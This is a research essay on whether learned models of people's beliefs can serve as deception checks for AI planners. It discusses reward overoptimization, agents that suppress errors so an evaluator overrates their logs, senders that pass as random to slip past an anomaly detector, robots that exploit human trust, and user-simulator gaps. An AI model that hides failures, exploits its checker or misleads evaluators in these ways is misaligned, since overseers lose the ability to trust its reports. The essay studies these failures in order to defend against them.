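More accurate reward models do not always train better policies. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) finds only a weak positive correlation between the accuracy of imperfect reward models and the quality of the resulting policies. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal for best-of-N, but notes that the role of accuracy can vary with the training method.

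Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* that a more accurate judge can produce a worse story writer. They trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some by writing out their reasoning and some by giving only a verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size, but writers trained with the verdict-only judges were rated higher in seven of eight matched settings. A reasoning judge with 79.2 per cent accuracy also produced a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 per cent accuracy.

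The ratings came from a gold model that was itself a verdict-only judge from the same family, so the reversal may partly reflect that model's biases. A different judge chose the stories from verdict-only training in just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one setting, the best-rated writer from verdict-only training opened 94 per cent of its stories with the same line, which few human readers would want. A gold model can make errors of its own, and Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is the gap between labels and what people really want.

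In earlier work, Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of policy and found that both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raychev and colleagues' results with reasoning judges complicate this finding. Their largest writer peaked at about step 130 and the next largest at about step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training, around step 460. Larger systems may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though training steps and KL divergence measure different things.

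### How far belief predictors resemble reward models

Like a reward model, a belief predictor learns about people from limited data, and a planner then searches for behaviour that the predictor scores well. Selection for errors and extrapolation beyond the data should therefore affect both kinds of model. Nobody has measured α and β for a deception check, so it is unknown whether the same curves apply.

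The deception check has one advantage over a reward model, which can score nonsense above any good answer. The penalty for falsity can't drop below zero, so the planner's score never exceeds U(π), and the predictor's errors can inflate that score only by removing a penalty that should have applied. A plan that creates no false beliefs has no such penalty to remove, so the damage should occur mainly where false beliefs help the planner, as they do for the house seller. This protection disappears if the developer also rewards the planner for correcting misconceptions, as belief misalignment does, because the planner can then gain from predicted corrections that no buyer took in.

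The predictor may also be wrong about the person, which affects many plans at once. The buyer in the earlier example treats each of the seller's statements as true with probability 0.95. If the predictor uses 0.7 instead, it predicts that the false statement "There is a garage" will raise the buyer's belief only to 0.37, when the real figure is 0.83. With λ at 1, the lie then scores 0.70 − 0.37 = 0.33, while the truthful "There is no garage" scores 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. The planner picks the lie even if these are the only two plans it compares, so limiting the search would not help.

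More data may not correct such an error either. In the experiments on reward models, the labels came directly from the gold standard, so more labels brought the proxy closer to it. A predictor trained on what people do may get no closer to their beliefs even with more data, as with Ann and her umbrella. In such cases, Aouad and colleagues' rule that more data justify more optimization would be misleading. Asking buyers directly largely avoids this problem when the facts are easy to check, but the quality of a story can't be checked that way.

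People also change in response to the planner, whereas a gold model stays fixed throughout an experiment. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, discuss this as performativity, where a system can change the data it learns from, as when recommendations alter what users like. Suppose buyers have been misled so often that they now treat a seller's statements as true with probability only 0.7. A seller who truthfully says that there is a garage then raises the buyer's belief to 0.37 instead of 0.83, so the falsity left after a true statement rises from 0.17 to 0.63. A predictor trained on the earlier, more trusting buyers would miss this change.

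Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can tell in advance where optimization starts to do harm. Gao and colleagues' successful forecast suggests that this claim is too strong when someone can measure the goal at low levels of optimization and extrapolate. To do this for a deception check, someone would have to measure b repeatedly as people adapt.

### Planning around the predictor

In the examples so far, the planner has no information about the predictor and finds its errors only by comparing plans. In the opening example, the planner has an even chance of choosing a deceptive plan when it compares about 340.

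A planner that has a model of the predictor can work out which misleading plans will pass. If that model shows that the predictor ignores remarks about previous owners, the planner can write the remark about parking on the first attempt. The number of plans it compares then no longer measures the optimization pressure, so limiting that number would give little protection. KL divergence could also be a poor measure, because a small, well-aimed change in behaviour may be enough to exploit an error.

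Gao and colleagues did not expect their 2022 models to be able to manipulate the evaluator, and warned that their curves might break down for models that can. In 2026, Wang and colleagues treated such manipulation as a present concern. They distinguished systems that manipulate the evaluator from systems that exaggerate superficial features, such as length or politeness.

Training can produce a similar result even if the seller has no model of the buyer's beliefs or of the predictor. Suppose the seller's reward for task success comes from real visits, while its penalty comes from b̂. Real visits depend on what buyers believe, so the reward carries information about b that the penalty lacks. Over thousands of conversations, training strengthens whatever phrases bring buyers to the house without raising the predicted falsity, and the seller develops a habit of hinting about parking.

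A single conversation would look the same whether the seller hints only out of trained habit or plans around the predictor. A developer could try to tell the two apart by replacing the predictor with one that catches the hint and telling the seller about the change. A seller acting from habit should keep hinting until further training stops it, while one that plans should switch to something else as soon as it learns of the replacement.

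## Behaviours that belief predictors misjudge

A planner can mislead people without saying anything false. It can leave something out, act where nobody is watching, or behave in a way that people misread because they don't expect it to plan around them. A belief predictor may misjudge what people believe in these cases, even if it accurately predicts how plain statements affect their beliefs.

### Silence

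Suppose a buyer gives a house a 0.5 probability of having a leaking roof. The buyer also thinks that a seller who knows of a leak would mention it three times in four, and that no seller would invent one. The seller says nothing about the roof. By Bayes' rule, the buyer's probability of a leak falls to

(0.25 × 0.5) / (0.25 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.2.

The roof does leak, so s = 1 and the falsity of the buyer's belief has risen from 0.5 to 0.8. A predictor that updates only on stated facts leaves the probability at 0.5, so if the developer penalizes increases in falsity, the seller receives no penalty.

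Suppose silence gives a 0.5 chance of a visit, admitting the leak gives a 0.3 chance, and λ is 1. The seller stays silent, which scores 0.5. With an accurate predictor, silence would score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, so the seller would mention the leak. Penalizing total falsity would make the seller admit the leak even with the faulty predictor, because silence would then score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. But the predictor still underestimates the falsity by 0.3, so the seller would stay silent if that made the chance of a visit greater than 0.8. With the same penalty and an accurate predictor, the seller would always do better to admit the leak.

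The more a buyer trusts sellers to disclose problems, the more silence misleads. If a buyer initially thinks a leak is as likely as not and expects sellers to disclose leaks nine times in ten, silence lowers the buyer's probability of a leak to 0.09. The seller can build that trust by mentioning that the gate sticks and a window is cracked, because the buyer will then expect the seller to mention a leak too. A predictor that counts stated facts finds two true remarks and no false ones. If the developer also rewards correcting the buyer's beliefs, as the belief misalignment metric does, the seller may earn credit for the remarks that made the silence more misleading.

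Other buyers may draw the opposite conclusion. Suppose a buyer thinks the owner of a sound roof would boast about it three times in four, and the owner of a leaking one would keep quiet. For this buyer, silence raises the probability of a leak from 0.5 to 0.8. If half of all buyers reason this way and half reason like the first buyer, the average belief after silence is still 0.5. A predictor trained to output the average would correctly give 0.5, which differs from every buyer's actual belief by 0.3.

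A developer can fix this gap by adding one number to the predictor, the chance that the buyer expects a seller to disclose a leak. But the predictor needs such a number for every subject on which silence could mislead, and there is no complete list of what a conversation leaves out. It seems sensible to start with the defects buyers normally expect to hear about, though this would miss silences about anything unusual.

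### Actions the observer cannot see

An agent can also create a false belief by controlling what evidence reaches the observer. In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, the evaluator sees only a log, and the agent can suppress errors. The agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on a graphics card. If the log mentions the drivers but not CUDA, the agent may have stopped there, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and suppressed the error.

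The evaluator assigns 1 point to installing the drivers and another 10 to installing CUDA successfully, but subtracts 5 for an open failure and 6 for a suppressed one. Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees a log without CUDA thinks it equally likely that the installation was never attempted or that it failed and the failure was suppressed. The evaluator then values that log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (1 − 6) = −2, which is higher than the value of an open failure, 1 − 5 = −4.

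| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Apparent value | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| installs CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Training on the evaluator's choices rewards the agent for what looks valuable to the evaluator, so the agent learns to suppress errors even though normal logging is worth more. With these values, normal logging would look better only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that an empty log hides a failure.

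Lang and colleagues define two ways in which such training can go wrong, both relative to a reference policy:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy looks better than the reference and has a higher average overestimate.
- Overjustification: the policy is worth less than the reference and has a lower average underestimate.

Suppressing errors is deceptive inflation relative to normal logging. One example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did. The supervisor ends up better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next.

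Lang and colleagues prove that one of these failures must occur whenever optimizing for appearances leads away from the best policy. Take a policy that looks best but isn't, and compare it with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. If what happened fully determines the log, the first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

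apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate.

The gap between a policy's apparent value and its true value equals its overestimate minus its underestimate. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimate or a lower underestimate. A higher overestimate together with a higher apparent value is called deceptive inflation. A lower underestimate together with a lower true value is called overjustification.

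The theorem covers only suboptimal policies, but an optimal policy can still lead the evaluator to overestimate it.

### More suspicion is not always a remedy

Making the evaluator more suspicious may not solve the problem. Suppose installing CUDA succeeds only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. With the evaluator's suspicion at 0.5, suppressing errors looks worth −0.7 and stopping looks worth −2. No amount of suspicion reverses this order, because stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while a suppressed installation produces it only on failure and otherwise produces a visible success.

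When the evaluator's suspicion rises to 0.9, the agent stops deceiving and switches to normal logging. However, it now openly attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look like a cover-up. This policy is wasteful, worth −2.5 compared with 1 for stopping, and it leaves no underestimate, so it is overjustification.

In another of the paper's examples, an agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a numerical library, or skip it. By default, NumPy's installer reports only errors, so an evaluator who sees no mention of NumPy is 90 per cent sure that it installed successfully. The agent therefore learns to skip the installation. If an attempt has a 50 per cent chance of success, attempting is worth 3 and skipping is worth 1, but skipping looks worth 5.5 to the evaluator.

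By the paper's definitions, skipping NumPy is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. An honest attempt has a small average underestimate of 0.25, because an evaluator who sees no errors isn't quite certain of success. Skipping removes that underestimate and has a lower true value, but the agent doesn't give up that value to inform anyone. The formal definition of overjustification is therefore broader than the student story suggests, and a policy that meets it may be plainly deceptive.

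Lang and colleagues ran simulations that varied the evaluator's suspicion and the size of the penalties. The trained agent changed its behaviour where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and in all but four NumPy cases.

### Predicting a mistaken belief

In these examples, the evaluator draws the wrong conclusion from the log, so the error is in the evaluator's own belief and not in a learned model of that belief. An ideal Bayesian evaluator who knew the agent's policy would value it correctly on average. For example, if the agent always suppressed errors, this evaluator would know that an empty log meant a failure.

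Suppose a developer adds a deception check to the first CUDA example, where U is the apparent value and F is the probability that the evaluator assigns to the wrong answer about whether the installation failed. The check needs a belief predictor that reproduces the evaluator's mistake. Such a predictor gives F = 0.5 after a suppressed failure, and failures happen half the time, so F averages 0.25. Suppressing errors has an apparent value 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 higher than normal logging, so the check prevents it whenever λ exceeds 4.

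If the predictor instead predicts that evaluators are 90 per cent sure an empty log hides a failure, it outputs a falsity of only 0.1 after a suppressed failure, or 0.05 on average. At λ = 10, suppressing errors then scores 4.5 − 0.5 = 4 and normal logging scores 3.5, so the planner suppresses errors. With the accurate predictor, suppressing errors would have scored 4.5 − 2.5 = 2. A predictor with access to the full list of commands could easily make this mistake, as could a belief reader with access to the true features of the house.

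Copying the evaluator's belief becomes harmful when the copy ends up in s, which is meant to record the true state. This could happen if the developer has no record of the commands and determines the true state by having people read the same logs. If those readers share the evaluator's belief, b̂ and s agree, and the measured falsity is zero however badly the agent misleads everyone. The record of the true state therefore has to come from a source free of the human mistakes that the predictor has to reproduce.

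Deceptive inflation also differs from F in that it measures error in the value the evaluator assigns, while F measures error in the belief itself. After a successful CUDA installation, an evaluator may be wrong about whether the agent tried to suppress errors, but this mistake doesn't add to the overestimate because both outcomes are worth 11. A developer who cares about that false belief has to include it in F.

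### Planners that reason more deeply than the observer

People who see everything the planner does may still not realize that it chose its behaviour for the effect on them. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that model each other to different depths. An agent at depth −1 doesn't model others, and each deeper agent assumes that others are one level below it. An agent cannot correctly identify an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does, because its hypotheses don't include such an opponent.

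The main example is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers a share of it, in steps of a tenth, to a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The receiver is at depth 0 and considers three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are greedy, and one gains from a deal only if it keeps more than a tenth of the money, while the other must keep more than half. Greedy senders start with offers near zero, and the receiver rejects these to push the offers up. A random sender doesn't respond to rejection, so the receiver's best policy against one is to accept anything.

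A greedy sender at depth 1 exploits this policy by passing as random. It starts with a fairly high offer, which a greedy sender at depth −1 would hardly ever make, and the receiver concludes that the offers are random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver keeps accepting them, because a random sender is as likely to make one sequence of 12 offers as any other, including one of very low offers. On average the sender keeps 40 per cent more than the receiver expects if its threshold is a tenth, and 70 per cent more if its threshold is half.

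None of the offers is a false statement. The false belief is about the sender, so a deception check would miss it if s contained only facts about the money.

### A detector for unfamiliar opponents

Alon and colleagues give the receiver an anomaly detector called the ℵ-mechanism. It runs two tests for each type of sender the receiver knows about, without inferring what the sender is doing.

1. It checks whether the offers are typical of that type. The detector simulates many sequences of offers from the type and compresses them with gzip, a standard program for shrinking files. If the real offers compress much more or much less than the simulated ones, the type fails. A sender that keeps repeating one low offer fails as a random type, because repetition compresses well.
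2. It checks whether the receiver's total earnings so far are within the range that the type would normally produce.

If a type fails either test, the receiver rules it out for the rest of the game. Once it has ruled out every type, the receiver concludes that it can't model the sender and rejects all further offers. This hurts the receiver too, but a sender that can foresee the rejection has a reason to avoid it.

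The detector made earnings more equal. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent. The sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and keep the receiver's earnings within the expected range.

A rough calculation shows why the earnings test's settings are hard to choose. If the receiver accepts everything, a random sender hands over 6 units in 12 rounds on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. Suppose the test fails senders whose total falls in the lowest or highest 5 per cent of simulated games. A deceiver can then pass the final test by handing over about 4.2 units and keeping 7.8. If the test instead fails the lowest and highest 30 per cent, the deceiver has to hand over about 5.4. But 60 per cent of random senders would then fail in the last round alone, and the receiver would stop cooperating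 with them even though they were not deceiving it.

The sender also simulates the receiver, including its detector, and looks for offers that stay just within the limits. Alon and colleagues describe the result as an example of Goodhart's law. They tried 25 combinations of settings. Against the sender with a threshold of a tenth, some combinations reduced the receiver's reward only slightly compared with having no detector, while others reduced it by more than 50 per cent. The sender with a threshold of half took part only when the settings were lenient. Across both deceptive senders, the receiver's average reward ranged from almost nothing to almost 0.5 per round. The paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether there were 50 or 20 runs per combination and on which values of one setting were harmful, so the general pattern is more reliable than the result for any particular setting.

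These losses also show that a more equal split isn't necessarily better for the receiver. If a game that would have ended 9 to 3 breaks off at 2 to 1, the sender earns twice as much as the receiver instead of three times as much, but the receiver earns only a third of what they would have. Deterrence may still be worthwhile if senders learn from it, but a developer would have to measure the receiver's earnings as well as the gap between sender and receiver.

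The sender's model of the receiver is accurate throughout. It correctly predicts that the receiver will take the sender for a random one, so b̂ equals b. A penalty on F(b̂, s), with the sender's true type included in s, would therefore penalize the deception. The check that fails is the receiver's detector, which tests offers and earnings instead of beliefs, so a sender can satisfy it while the receiver's belief remains just as false.

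### Misjudging how suspicious people are

A belief predictor can fail by assuming that people reason more deeply than they do. Alon and colleagues simulated a game in which one player knows which of two payoff tables applies and the other must infer it from the first player's moves. An informed player at depth 1 bluffs by playing as if the other table applied. An opponent at depth 0 believed the bluff, and the bluffer finished 7 points ahead on average. An opponent at depth 2 worked out the true table from the same moves and gained 2 points a round at the bluffer's expense. A predictor that assumes depth 2 would therefore predict little false belief from a bluff that completely misleads an opponent at depth 0.

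The same mistake is possible with physical robots. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, consider a person and a robot setting a table. In each of two turns, both can carry up to two plates, though not at the same time. Each gains 1 for every plate on the table and loses θ times the square of the number of plates it carries in a turn, for effort. θ is 0.2 for the robot and 0.25 for the person, who doesn't know the robot's θ.

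Carrying a second plate in the same turn adds 1 to the robot's reward but subtracts an extra θ × (2² − 1²) = 3θ, so a robot that isn't trying to influence anyone brings two plates if θ is below one-third. If the robot brings only one, a trusting person concludes that θ is above one-third, meaning that the robot finds plates hard to carry. The robot exploits this by bringing one plate and then waiting.

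| | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot doesn't exploit the person's uncertainty | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Robot exploits the person's trust | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

A trusting person who starts out fairly sure that θ is low and then sees the single plate estimates θ at 0.43, more than twice its true value. A rational person with the same starting belief, who knows that the robot may be trying to influence them, estimates it at 0.22. If falsity is the distance from the true θ, a predictor that assumes people are rational outputs 0.02 for the trusting person, when the actual falsity is 0.23. A planner that relies on this predictor would have almost nothing to stop it from misleading people who trust it.

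Caution doesn't always protect people either. Even a rational person who starts out thinking all values of θ from 0 to 1.5 are equally likely ends with an estimate of 4/7 and carries two plates. One plate is then consistent with so many kinds of robot that the person can't tell a weak one from a lazy one.

Losey and Sadigh also simulated a person and a robot pushing a table towards a goal. A robot that modelled the person as trusting first pushed the table away from the goal, which convinced the person that reaching it was a low priority for the robot. The person took over, and the total cost was lower for both of them than with the other robot strategies. A penalty on false beliefs would discourage this behaviour even though the person benefits from it. When the simulated person didn't learn from the robot's actions, the first push was wasted, and the robot could do worse than robots with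 simpler strategies. A developer can notice that mistake in the robot's own results, which wouldn't reveal that a belief predictor underestimates falsity.

Ten volunteers then balanced a pendulum on a simulated cart with the help of a virtual robot. In five trials the robot always helped. In five others it first pushed the pendulum off balance to get the person more involved. Participants did more of the work in those trials, and the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. Afterwards, the participants rated statements about the robot from 1 to 7.

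| Topic of the statements | Robot always helped | Robot unbalanced the pendulum first | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the robot's objective | 5.45 | 5.05 | 0.38 |
| The robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright | 5.60 | 3.45 | < 0.001 |
| I adapted to the robot | 3.75 | 5.10 | < 0.01 |

The robot's objective in both cases included keeping the pendulum upright, so participants had a less accurate idea of that objective when the robot unbalanced the pendulum. They felt about equally sure in both cases that they understood it, though a study of ten people could have missed a moderate difference. Asking people whether they understand a system is therefore a poor substitute for asking what they believe about it.

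The ratings probably overstate how wrong the participants were. One statement behind the second row was that the robot's objective differed from the participant's. This was partly true, because the robot's objective also included getting the person involved. The experiment shows that a behaviour suggested by a model of trusting people can mislead real people, but not how often a planner would find such behaviour by itself, because the robot followed a fixed rule instead of planning its moves.

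## Experiments that train agents against models of people

To test a deception check directly, researchers would have to optimize a planner against a learned belief predictor and measure what real observers believe at several levels of optimization. In the house sale, they would train the predictor on the reported beliefs of real buyers, then train a seller on U(π) − λF(b̂, s), where U counts visits so that some false beliefs increase it. They would save copies of the seller at, say, five KL divergences from its starting policy. Each copy would talk to new buyers, who would then report what they believe about the house. If F(b, s) fell along with F(b̂, s) at all five distances, the check would be working. If F(b̂, s) kept falling while F(b, s) levelled off or rose, the seller would be overoptimized, and the researchers would know roughly at what distance this began.

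Nobody seems to have published this experiment, although relevant work is spread over enough fields that one could be easy to miss. Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their house seller only with simulated buyers. Expense may be one reason for the gap. Suppose falsity varies between buyers with a standard deviation of 0.3. Researchers would then need about 565 buyers at each level of optimization, or some 2,800 for all five levels, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of 0.05 between two levels at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold.

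Most of the closely related experiments train an agent with a user simulator (a language model that plays the human) and then test the agent with a different simulator. A few test the agent with people but record their choices or preferences instead of their beliefs about the facts. Other researchers have trained models on the approval of real people, which removes the simulator but leaves the incentive to mislead.

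### How simulated users differ from real ones

Agent developers often use τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. A language model plays the customer, then a program checks whether the agent has left the company's database in the right state. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across 165 tasks. Three separate groups of people worked through the same tasks, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from each other.

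Their fidelity score is the average of six components. Four of them compare how often simulated and real customers show particular behaviours, such as being polite or asking for clarification. If a behaviour has frequency M in the simulator and H in people, it scores

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H).

The other two components compare the ratings that customers gave the agent and the agent's success rate on tasks of similar difficulty.

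| Component | Best simulator (DeepSeek-V3.1) | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Information given per turn | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Ratings of the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| Agent's success rate | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Average | 76.0 | 92.7 |

The formula is lenient enough that a simulator showing a behaviour twice as often as people do still scores 67, so a score of 76.0 is compatible with large differences. The largest gap is in communication style, which may not matter much for a deception check. The gap in ratings is more worrying, because the ratings measure how the simulator evaluates the agent. Simulated customers were too positive about the agent and too cooperative. They tended to give all their information at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tried something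 else where a person might have objected.

More recent models have the same problem. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report in *MIMESIS* that an agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6 per cent of τ-bench conversations with real users. When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user, the same agent succeeded in 82.4 to 84.4 per cent. Two small models with no special training as users made the tasks too hard, and the agent's success rate fell about 15 or 16 points below its rate with real users. Simulators trained for the role came closer, with errors of at most 10.3 points.

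The agent stayed the same throughout both comparisons, so they measure the simulators' error on behaviour that was not selected to exploit them. For a belief predictor, the equivalent would be the average distance between b̂ and b before any optimization.

### Training with one simulator and testing with another

In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tracked an agent's performance during training, so their experiment comes closest of these to showing an overoptimization curve. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. The reward came from comparing the final database with the correct one, so the agent could not earn it by impressing a judge. It could still exploit quirks in the simulated customer's replies, for instance by learning to phrase questions so that the customer gave extra hints.

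The researchers ran the simulator at two temperatures. Temperature controls how much a language model's output varies. A model that picks between two words with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 will pick the first word about 98 per cent of the time at temperature 0.1, so a customer simulated at 0.1 is highly predictable.

The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards, and earned them sooner, than the one trained with the more varied customer (temperature 1). When Zeng and colleagues tested the first agent with DeepSeek-V3.2 again playing the customer, its success rate on the shop's tasks stayed high to the end of training. With GPT-4.1 as the customer, its success rate rose until about step 600 or 700 and then dropped sharply. The second agent's performance with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the first.

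A developer who tested only with the training simulator would have chosen the wrong agent without any evidence of the mistake. The rise and fall resembles the curves that Gao and colleagues found for reward models, with GPT-4.1 in place of their gold model. But GPT-4.1 is also only a model of a customer. The drop shows that the agent's later learning was specific to DeepSeek-V3.2, and an agent's performance with people might peak earlier, later or not at all. LOGIGEN's main training runs used no KL penalty, and if the same was true here, nothing kept the agent near its starting policy.

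Raising the temperature is an easy way to make a simulator more varied, but it only makes the model's less likely replies more common. A simulated buyer that almost never connects a remark about parking with a garage will still rarely do so at temperature 1. Zeng and colleagues suggest going further by adding interruptions, a range of personas and simulators built on different models.

Simulator errors can also build up over a conversation. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how much. Let δᵢ be the average distance, at turn i, between the simulator's distribution of replies and that of real users, where the distance adds up the differences in probability over all possible replies. If the reward per turn is at most R and a conversation has H turns, the agent's expected total reward with real users differs from its total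 with the simulator by at most

R Σ (H − i) δᵢ, summed over i from 0 to H − 1.

An early error has a larger weight because it can change every later turn. Suppose a simulated user always accepts a flawed edit to a document, while real users reject it one time in ten. The distance is then 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If every turn has an error of this size and R is 1, the limit is 3 for a conversation of five turns and 11 for one of ten. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total over ten turns cannot exceed 10, so a limit of 11 guarantees nothing. The theorem gives a worst case, and real errors may partly cancel out.

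The theorem averages δᵢ over the conversations that the trained agent has with real users. A simulator that is accurate in ordinary conversations may therefore still have a large δᵢ once training has pushed the agent towards conversations that the simulator models poorly.

One remedy is to build a better simulator. Phan and colleagues trained theirs, whose larger version has 9 billion parameters, on human conversations and on 13 behaviours they found in real users, such as changing the requirements halfway through or failing to answer a question. Some of the conversations came with people's own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply, so the simulator writes a private thought before each public message. This makes it more like a belief predictor than the other simulators, although the thoughts concern motives and reactions more than beliefs about facts.

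The researchers then froze the MIMESIS simulator and used it to train an agent. They trained a second agent with GPT-5.5 as the user and tested both in eight environments, with nine simulators that neither agent had encountered in training. The agent trained with MIMESIS had a mean score of 29.54, compared with 26.10 for the agent trained with GPT-5.5, and it scored higher with all nine simulators, by 1.46 to 4.55 points. The mean rose to 31.09 with a further method, in which another model reads the simulated user's private thoughts and next message and writes a note on how the agent could have replied better. Training then gives more weight to the parts of the agent's reply that the agent assigns a higher probability when the note is included in its input.

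These results support training on realistic simulated users, but they don't show when training starts to do harm. Phan and colleagues show training curves for 100 steps, while the decline in LOGIGEN began after 600 or more. The two set-ups differ too much to compare step counts directly, so a later decline remains possible. Coaching from private thoughts could also cause problems in a deception check, because it would give the planner detailed feedback on the thoughts the predictor assigns to a person. The planner could use that feedback to clear up misunderstandings, or to learn more quickly which misleading remarks the predictor rates as harmless.

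### Testing the trained agents with people

A test with an unfamiliar simulator can be too optimistic. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulators and tested two of them on people. One of these two was trained with a language model instructed to play a user, and the other with the same language model after further training on messages from real users. Everything else stayed the same, including the language models that judged each simulated conversation and supplied the reward.

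In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. In each of at least five turns, they saw replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one.

| Tested with | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with simulator based on real messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing simulator (score out of 100) | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
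| Simulator based on real messages (score out of 100) | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| People (share preferring it to the untrained assistant) | – | 50.6% | 58.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score by 20 points when it talked to that simulator and by 12 points when it talked to the other one. With people, the trained assistant did about as well as the untrained one. It scored 50.6 per cent against the untrained assistant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 46.5 to 54.9, so a small improvement is possible, but not one as large as the simulated scores suggest.

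Part of the discrepancy may come from the judges, because the same language models that rewarded the assistant in training also scored it with the second simulator. Some of the 12 points could therefore come from the assistant learning to write what those judges score highly. On a benchmark of real users' tasks, scored by different judges, the assistant beat its untrained version 55.4 per cent of the time. The human study also covered only writing, while the simulated conversations were more varied.

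The second simulator did rank the two trained assistants in the right order. Scores from unfamiliar simulators, such as those in LOGIGEN and MIMESIS, may therefore be better for choosing between training methods than for estimating how much real users will benefit.

A simulator's realism score doesn't reliably predict its value in training either. Suh and colleagues modelled their more successful simulator on an earlier one, UserLM, but UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 for fidelity in Zhou and colleagues' τ-bench comparison, well below the best general-purpose models. The tasks were different, and a simulator that writes like someone chatting online may do badly as an airline customer. The effect of simulator size was also mixed. Replacing the role-playing model with a larger and newer one brought no significant gain, but a larger model trained on real messages produced a better assistant.

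Unlike most of the others, this study ends with judgments from real people. However, it compares assistants only after training has finished, so it can't show a rise followed by a fall during training. It also records which reply people preferred, and people can prefer a reply that leaves them with a false belief.

### Planning with an imperfect model of a partner

Agents that plan with a model of a person may need a more accurate model than agents that only train with one. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup together in a shared kitchen. They trained one model to imitate human players using some of the players' recorded games, and a second using the rest. The second model played the human partner in tests,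 so the first was a realistic but imperfect approximation of that partner.

A planner that had the exact model of its partner did better than one that expected its partner to plan jointly with it. A planner that used a second model instead could do much worse, because it and its partner got stuck. The researchers could run the planners in only two kitchen layouts, but the result is still worrying because both models imitated people playing the same game, and a developer who compared each model with a sample of human moves might well have found both acceptable.

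Reinforcement learning was less sensitive than planning to errors in the model. Agents trained with the first model worked better than agents trained only with copies of themselves, both with the simulated partner and, overall, with real people. This may be because a trained agent has encountered many different situations with its imperfect partner, while a planner bases each move on the prediction for that moment.

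### Optimization that does carry over to people

In some experiments, behaviour optimized against a learned model has worked on people much as intended. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's choices in simple tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the network and tested the adversary on new participants.

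In one task, participants chose repeatedly between two options. Before each choice, the adversary decided which options would give a reward, with the aim of making people favour one target option. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options over the whole game, so it could control only their timing. People still picked the target about 70 per cent of the time. The adversary had never been trained against a person, so the network must have captured something real about how people learn from rewards.

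That experiment measured choices, but *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a narrow belief about who had written a message. The researchers trained a language model to write replies that a particular user might have written. A larger language model compared each reply with the user's real one and gave higher rewards to replies that seemed more likely to be the real user's. The researchers then showed 360 people pairs of replies, along with the user's earlier messages, and asked which reply the real user had written.

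In conversations with chatbots, people mistook the generated reply for the user's real one 49 per cent of the time before this training and 57 per cent after it. For Reddit comments, the share rose from 41 to 50 per cent. Training against a model's judgment therefore made real people's beliefs about authorship less accurate. On Reddit, however, a method that rewarded only similarity to the user's real reply fooled people about as often.

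In preliminary experiments, the trained model also exploited the judge, learning to write replies that the judge rated as more human than the real ones. The researchers then capped the reward at 5 on the judge's scale of 1 to 7, so that the model gained nothing from higher ratings. Such a cap works somewhat like a threshold on predicted falsity.

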